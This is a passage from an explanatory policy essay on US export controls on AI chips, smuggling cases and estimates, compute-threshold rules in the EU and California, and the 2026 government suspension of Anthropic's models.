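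The companies have provided little of this evidence. They appeared soon after the tools improved, which fits the medical-risk explanation. Bootstrap Bio failed to raise more money, which fits the explanation that the payoff is small. But Denecke also blamed investors' poor grasp of the technology, and Eriona Hysolli, the other founder of Manhattan Genomics, thinks uncertainty about regulation may put investors off. The quarrel that ended Manhattan Genomics is not evidence for or against any of the explanations.

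For now, the case does not refute Barnett and colleagues, because neither cloning nor embryo editing offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. It does count against the broader idea that someone will always find a way, since the one person who did changed very little. But the Berkeley geneticist Fyodor Urnov, one of the companies' sharpest critics, told the *Financial Times* that they cannot be stopped. A pregnancy in the Emirates or Honduras would be the first real sign that he is right.

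## American export controls on AI chips

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, whereas editing an embryo takes no scarce material. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips on sale, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The United States claims authority over any advanced chip made with American technology, so it can restrict sales even though the factories are abroad. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China. Officials have revised the controls every year since, including three times in 2026, sometimes to close a gap and sometimes to let more chips through.

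### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. The connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. A month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but had a slower connection. It followed with the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. Nvidia sold both chips openly and lawfully.

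The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the loophole with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The new limits ignored a chip's connections to other chips and measured only its calculating power. This measure, called total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of binary digits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. BIS also limited performance per square millimetre, to stop makers from selling several small chips in place of a large one. But Chinese companies could keep using the many H800s they had already bought. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of them.

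Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. It scored about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. It had only 15% of an H100's calculating power but faster memory, which helps more with running a finished model than with training one. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before BIS began requiring a licence in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

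The government reversed this ban in July 2025. In the three months it lasted, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips into China, the *Financial Times* reported. China then imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports.

### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory, in return for a 25% fee to the government. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, limits shipments to China to half of the product's American sales, and requires an independent American laboratory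 to test samples before export. With these changes the government openly withdrew part of its own restriction.

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Former US official Chris McGuire noted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military, such as Tencent and Alibaba. The approved chips have at least as much computing power as 879,000 H100s, which is a third more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025.

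Hardly any of these chips seem to have arrived. None had arrived by May. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been very few shipments, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the chips. China had also discouraged its companies from buying American chips, though it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

### Chinese subsidiaries in other countries

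The 2023 revision also required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license chip exports worldwide. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, so some exporters could conclude that the older requirement had lapsed too.

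On Friday 29 May 2026 an unsigned paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That Sunday the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026), which stated that the licence requirement had applied since 2023. An unnamed chip industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap in the controls. Nvidia said that it couldn't have shipped any, because a separate government letter already required it to get licences. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless server makers or distributors resold the chips. The guidance let existing data centres keep their chips.

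McGuire pointed out that the guidance left another gap. Since January 2025, BIS had required TSMC and other contract chipmakers to run extra checks to make sure their customers weren't fronts for Chinese companies. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had weakened those checks too, and BIS did not tighten them until November 2026.

The Entity List, the government's trade blacklist, has a similar problem because it identifies companies by name, and they can change their names. After the United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019, former executives started Nettrix with Sugon's technology and customers, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Inspur Group, another server maker, in 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. That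 September, BIS extended each listing to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Six weeks later, it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless officials extended it, according to BIS (2025).

### Memory chips

An AI processor needs six to eight units of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to prevent idle time. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's supply. BIS first restricted this memory in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the change as an attempt to close loopholes in advance.

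In November 2026 a smuggler explained to *The Information* how to evade the American export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rules classify a finished device by the performance of its processor, so the smuggler's company packages restricted memory with a weak processor and exports the device legally. Couriers then smuggle the devices from Hong Kong to Shenzhen, where workshops remove the memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*. British exporters had used the opposite method, splitting a forbidden machine into permitted parts. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids both problems by covering parts as well as whole weapons.

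The method is expensive because removal ruins many of the memory chips. One unit of HBM3E, a recent type of this memory, costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. American and South Korean officials had not announced a remedy by early December.

### Renting chips abroad

For four years Chinese companies could also lawfully rent restricted chips in other countries and use them over the internet. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way.

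A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. The limit also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. Running at 40% of full speed for three months, 750 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. According to the National Law Review (2026), linked data centres count as one, so splitting a job between them doesn't avoid the limit. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

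The rule depends on suppliers knowing who a data centre's customers are. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), suppliers must therefore obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, and if it refuses to provide them, the suppliers are legally presumed to know of a forbidden use. The one exception based on purpose is for systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and viewers. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including an unenforced control on the export of model weights.

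The table sets out how long each gap lasted, counted from the date of the rule or decision that created it.

| Gap | Kind of failure | Opened | Closed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | loophole | October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 months |
| H20 | loophole, then exit | November 2023 | April 2025, reopened in July | 17 months at first |
| Subsidiaries abroad | loophole created by a partial exit | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months |
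| H200 | partial exit | January 2026 | still open in law | 11 months so far |
| Memory | loophole, then evasion | December 2024 | still open | 24 months so far |
| Remote access | loophole | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 months |

The A800, the H800, the H20 and the memory packages took ingenuity, but the other gaps required very little. The government created the gap for subsidiaries by accident and approved the H200 on purpose, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad because no rule stopped them. BIS took 12 to 18 months to deal with the chips that Nvidia had openly designed around its limits, and about four years to limit the most obvious gap, remote access.

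### How many chips reached China illegally

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power but about 3% of the world's.

Its researchers built two models, one estimating how many smuggled chips leave the lawful supply chain and the other how many reach buyers in China. The estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to do both. The diversion model adds up the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and news investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracts an allowance for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling.

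The resale model starts in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers openly seek customers. It multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. Epoch AI blended this model, which has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with the diversion model, which has a median of 530,000.

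The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes 10 to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It estimates the total by dividing the amount detected by the share detected. At a 25% detection rate, the diversion model's median implies that about 130,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China. If that is 80% of the trade, the total is about 165,000. If it is 10%, the total is 1.3 million.

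The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both draw on some of the same news reports. Two cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for about nine tenths of the alleged diversions. Two earlier estimates are similar, at 140,000 chips for 2024 alone and 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but the second builds on the first, and Epoch AI's resale model also draws on it.

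In October 2026, Nvidia described the chip diversion that authorities and journalists had found as insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan-based sales manager Steven Chang and contractor Willy Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers and secretly sent many of them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China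 in a few weeks of April and May 2025. To deceive auditors, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, and Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto them.

In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea establishes Sun's part in the conspiracy, but no court has ruled on the full $2.5 billion. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

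Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as an allegation and says that possibly none of them went to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the export controls, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

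BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officers in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). But BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). By then the case had become a national scandal. American officials suspected Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of working for Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted an affair with her and resigned, returning after 11 days. China calls the spying accusation groundless.

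McGuire said the blacklisting left a loophole because BIS had omitted a footnote that extends such bans to chips made abroad, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's. BIS replied that other rules already cover those chips wherever they are made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

### Checking where the chips are

Both cases depended on whether servers were where their owner said they were. BIS has too few staff to visit every data centre, and the Supermicro indictment shows how a visit can go wrong. Modern AI chips can help because they can prove their identity electronically. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which returns a signed reply. The round-trip time gives a maximum distance to the chip, since no signal travels faster than light.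 Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem nearer.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some form of location check compulsory. The bill also allows site inspections or sworn statements, which are easier to fake than signals. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology,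 a research centre at Georgetown University, found that using signals to check location would also be the cheapest option.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-checking software, which already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days later congressional leaders reached a final agreement to attach the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of those two would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The other would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. Congress passes a defence bill every year but had not yet passed this one.

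Location checks would make large diversions much harder to hide for long. They would not bring back or switch off a chip already in China. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year in which every advanced chip would have to verify a licence before going online.

### Chinese and American computing power

Chinese companies lawfully owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned more than 70%. Including smuggled chips raises China's share to 8–9% on Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, and to about 13% at the top of its range. On the central estimate, the five companies had about eight times as much computing power as all of China, not counting what Chinese companies rented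 abroad.

The controls don't explain the whole difference, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. But the licence applications suggest that Chinese companies wanted many more chips than they could get. In six months, suppliers applied to sell them 3.4 million chips, which would have had nearly three times the computing power that Chinese companies lawfully owned at the end of 2025. Some suppliers may have asked for more than they expected to sell, but smuggling prices also suggest that demand exceeded supply. In the cases where Epoch AI gives both prices, Chinese buyers paid between 1.3 and 2 times the manufacturer's price. British machine smugglers had charged an average of 25% for a complete cotton mill.

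Chinese substitutes are also expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about as much as Nvidia's B200 but has only half the computing power of an H100. Since a B200 has more than twice an H100's power, a Huawei customer pays at least four times as much as a B200 customer for the same computing power. This is the best argument that the controls work despite the leaks. Each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, and China would need millions of them to catch up.

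The effect on Chinese AI models is less clear. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which many people saw as a major step towards matching the best American models. That might mean good engineers can manage with fewer chips. But Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says Moonshot, DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. If DePue is right, Kimi K3 is evidence that the banned chips helped, and cutting off the supply could still slow Chinese developers down.

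Critics argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Soon after the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese products would fill the gap left by American ones. BIS answered that it would keep the controls as narrow as it could. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, and DeepSeek plans to train its next major model on Huawei chips in 2027. Gladstone made the same complaint in 1843 about Belgian machine-makers, whose business had grown while Britain refused to export its own machines.

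The British comparison also suggests that relaxing the controls now might not undo the damage. Zurich's workshops stopped making cotton machinery when Britain began to license machine exports, because they could not compete. But when the United States allowed H20 exports again in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, which protected Huawei from that competition. China may have decided after 2022 that it could no longer rely on American suppliers. However, it had been subsidising its own chip industry for years before the controls began, so it would probably have built up Huawei anyway, only more slowly.

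How quickly Huawei catches up depends largely on things that other American controls restrict, especially chipmaking machines and memory. Huawei has reportedly told customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip, which it expects to match Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. The Chinese company CXMT expects to mass-produce suitable memory by the end of 2026, but so far too many of its units are faulty.

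## Limits set by the computing power used in training

Export controls govern who may buy AI chips. Other laws regulate how developers use the chips once training a model takes more than a stated amount of compute. Governments tried the same kind of threshold on warships between 1922 and 1936.

### The naval treaties

In the Washington treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and agreed, with a few exceptions, to start none for ten years. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, but each could displace at most 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. Most cruisers built during the First World War had been half that size or smaller. All five navies soon began building them to the maximum tonnage and gun size.

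The London treaty of 1930 capped the cruiser fleets of the three largest navies but exempted most warships of up to 600 tons. Japan therefore designed torpedo boats below that size and put so many weapons on them that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing 100 of its crew. Japan also built large cruisers that counted towards a separate allowance because they carried 6.1-inch guns, then replaced those guns with 8-inch ones once the treaties had lapsed.

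Some navies cheated. The treaties provided no inspectors, and each navy reported the size of its own ships. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit by about 10% or more. The British learned that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was over the limit only because it needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size.

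Despite all this, Britain, the United States and Japan started no battleships between the end of 1922 and the beginning of 1937. A navy could hide an extra thousand tons in a cruiser, but it could not hide a battleship, which took years to build. The treaties lost more of their value to erosion than to cheating, as aircraft carriers replaced battleships as the most important warships. The Washington treaty had let Japan turn two unfinished hulls into the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

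### Why laws count training compute

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. They can estimate the total before they start. For many language models it is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training text. They can also work it out from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days. The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in its guidelines and accepts estimates that are within 30% of the true figure.

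A compute threshold lets officials identify the leading developers without testing thousands of models. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that this made sense when a model's ability depended mainly on compute and a few large laboratories did all the biggest training runs.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission may apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

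Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to recall a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information that month.

California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law requires developers to publish safety plans and transparency reports, and it protects employees who report dangers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Only companies with revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. President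 Biden's 2023 executive order also required developers to report training runs above the same threshold to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

None of these laws bans training a model, whatever its size. Developers who cross a threshold have to do more testing and paperwork, which gives them much less reason to look for a way around the law than a ban would. The laws' record so far is therefore poor evidence of how well a ban would work.

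The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10²⁵, although the Act requires the Commission to update the figure when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary (European Commission, *Article 51*). Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

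Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as training budgets grow. Epoch AI found only one model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. But if the aim is to cover every model that can do a particular kind of harm, the threshold has to fall as training methods improve.

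### How fast training methods improve

DeepSeek's V3 model rivalled leading American models at the end of 2024. It uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU threshold. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given ability, made this possible.

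The best-known estimate, from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists similar results from other methods. In image recognition, the compute needed halved every 9 months. The price of running open-weight models fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

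The highest estimate is that the compute needed to match an earlier model's scores falls by a factor of about 60 each year. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to superintelligence. The paper also averages the same data another way, which gives a factor of 16. Scher's own guess for the next year was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

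These estimates differ partly because the analysis of 231 models measured how well each model predicted text, whereas Scher used scores on tests of ability. Developers can raise test scores with little extra computing power by training on similar questions, by teaching a model to reason in steps or by copying a stronger model. The last two methods probably also reduce the computing power needed for dangerous abilities, but training on similar questions may not.

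The data are also limited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with similar training budgets and found that the fastest yearly gain in ability was 16 times the slowest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

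Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such methods, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so some of what looks like steady invention may be the effect of larger training runs. If so, a cap on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it, though nobody knows by how much.

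The difference between 3 and 60 times a year matters a great deal to a legislator. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(*r*) years. The table applies this to an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²³ FLOP is enough | Time until one H100 could do it in a year |
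|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months | 71 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 19 months |

The highest rate, a 60-fold gain in efficiency each year, cannot last long. After six years at that rate, a single H100 could do in less than half a second what now takes 10²⁵ FLOP. But even two years of it would make most fixed thresholds useless.

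### Running models longer, copying them and spreading out the work

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by running it longer, for example by letting it reason at length or choose the best of many answers. According to Ansari, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may need only 10²⁴ in one run this way. But an estimate from 2023 implies that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 to 100 makes each answer take about ten times as much compute. A company with millions of users would find that expensive, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer might not.

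None of the three thresholds counts compute used after training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a score that adds the logarithms of both kinds of compute, with a weight for each. However, a developer can't know in advance how long other people will run a model, especially if they can download it.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, "parent" model. The Commission's guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but not the compute used to train the parent. A model distilled from a parent that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could therefore have an official total of only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The naval treaties had a similar gap, because a ship's official tonnage excluded its fuel. But distillation requires a capable parent, so it mostly spreads abilities that someone has already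 achieved.

Developers can also start from an open-weight model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

Spreading training over many sites does not reduce the total compute, so a law based on that total still applies, but a breach becomes harder to detect. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. With newer methods, each site can work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing results, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Fifty sites with 200 H100s each could in principle perform 10²⁵ FLOP in just over three weeks, although coordinating them would add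 some time. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, suits this arrangement because it needs fewer updates between chips.

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) discusses several remedies: governments could limit the memory or the number of chips at unmonitored sites, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. But lower limits would bring many more sites under inspection, and a competent group could disguise its traffic. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not Matthew Barnett, the co-founder of Mechanize.)

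### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response to this erosion is to lower the threshold regularly. If legislators started at 10²⁵ and divided it by 3 each year, they would reach 10²³ in just over four years. The Commission's guidelines already use 10²³ as a rough threshold for general-purpose models, because training a model with a billion weights typically takes that much computation. A law meant for a few of the world's richest companies would then also cover university laboratories and small start-ups.

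Legislators would also have to act quickly. American officials took about 18 months to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability falls about fivefold at the lowest estimated rate and more than 400-fold at the highest. A cautious threshold could allow for a fivefold fall, but not a 400-fold one. An automatic yearly cut to the threshold would avoid the delay, but officials would have to choose the size of the cut without knowing the true rate.

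### Tests of ability and company-level triggers

A law can cover models based on what they can do instead of how much compute was used to train them. The AI Act partly does this, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. This approach handles distillation and running models for longer better than a compute threshold does, but officials can test a model only once it exists. That may be early enough for a law on safety reports, but it is too late for one that forbids making dangerous models. Testing is also immature. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and Peter Barnett says it is hard to turn test results into a level of risk.

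Another possibility is to regulate companies instead of models. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying rules to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research. Better algorithms do not bring such a company below the spending threshold, and it can't escape the rules by splitting its work into smaller training runs. But a company-level trigger misses small groups that distil or modify other people's models. California tests revenue instead of research spending, so a new laboratory with billions from investors and few sales would avoid the heavier duties. It also applies this test on top of the compute threshold, which narrows the law and does not stop the compute threshold from eroding.

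### Restricting research

Peter Barnett argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. Officials could track and regularly interview the relatively few people able to advance the most capable models. A government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and AI systems that can do the research themselves would make watching people much less useful.

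A cap on compute might slow research into better algorithms without any rule restricting ideas, because researchers need chips for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading open-weight models. Researchers could still have developed about half of them with only eight H100s, so a cap on compute alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

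Restricting research directly would have the most serious drawbacks of these responses. Governments would have to police publications and private conversations, including work that makes medical or scientific AI cheaper. American courts have treated source code as protected speech since the encryption cases of the 1990s, so such a law would face a serious legal challenge there. A published method is also as easy to copy as PGP was, so one leak could undo years of secrecy.

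### Why the largest training runs stay visible

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but they also help the biggest developers. A company that learns to train its current model with a tenth of the compute will usually use the savings to train a better one. The most capable models therefore tend to come from the largest training runs, which may use 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Clusters this large are hard to hide because only a few suppliers can provide the chips and they use so much power. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes.

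A threshold can therefore give warning of abilities that will soon be widely available. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models in October 2026 were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. A government that knew what the largest models could do would have roughly that long to prepare before anyone could download a model with the same abilities.

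A ban on large training runs would remove this warning, because nobody would train a bigger model under supervision. Small groups would gradually approach whatever the ban was meant to prevent. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today and the largest run anyone could hide uses 10²⁴. The ban would prevent the ability for about six years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, but for only about 20 months if it fell by a factor of 60. Finding hidden chips or slowing research would lengthen either period.

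The ban would also have to begin before anyone trained such a model. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

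## Government control over the release of advanced models

A government can still try to control who uses a powerful model after a company has trained it. The United States tried this in the summer of 2026, first with a voluntary scheme and then, ten days later, with export controls that forced Anthropic's two most capable models offline.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted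 partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and a clause in the order rules out reading the scheme as a mandatory licence.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

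Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the United States had never applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. Officials counted using a model over the internet as an export, although Chinese companies could still lawfully rent restricted chips over the internet until November.

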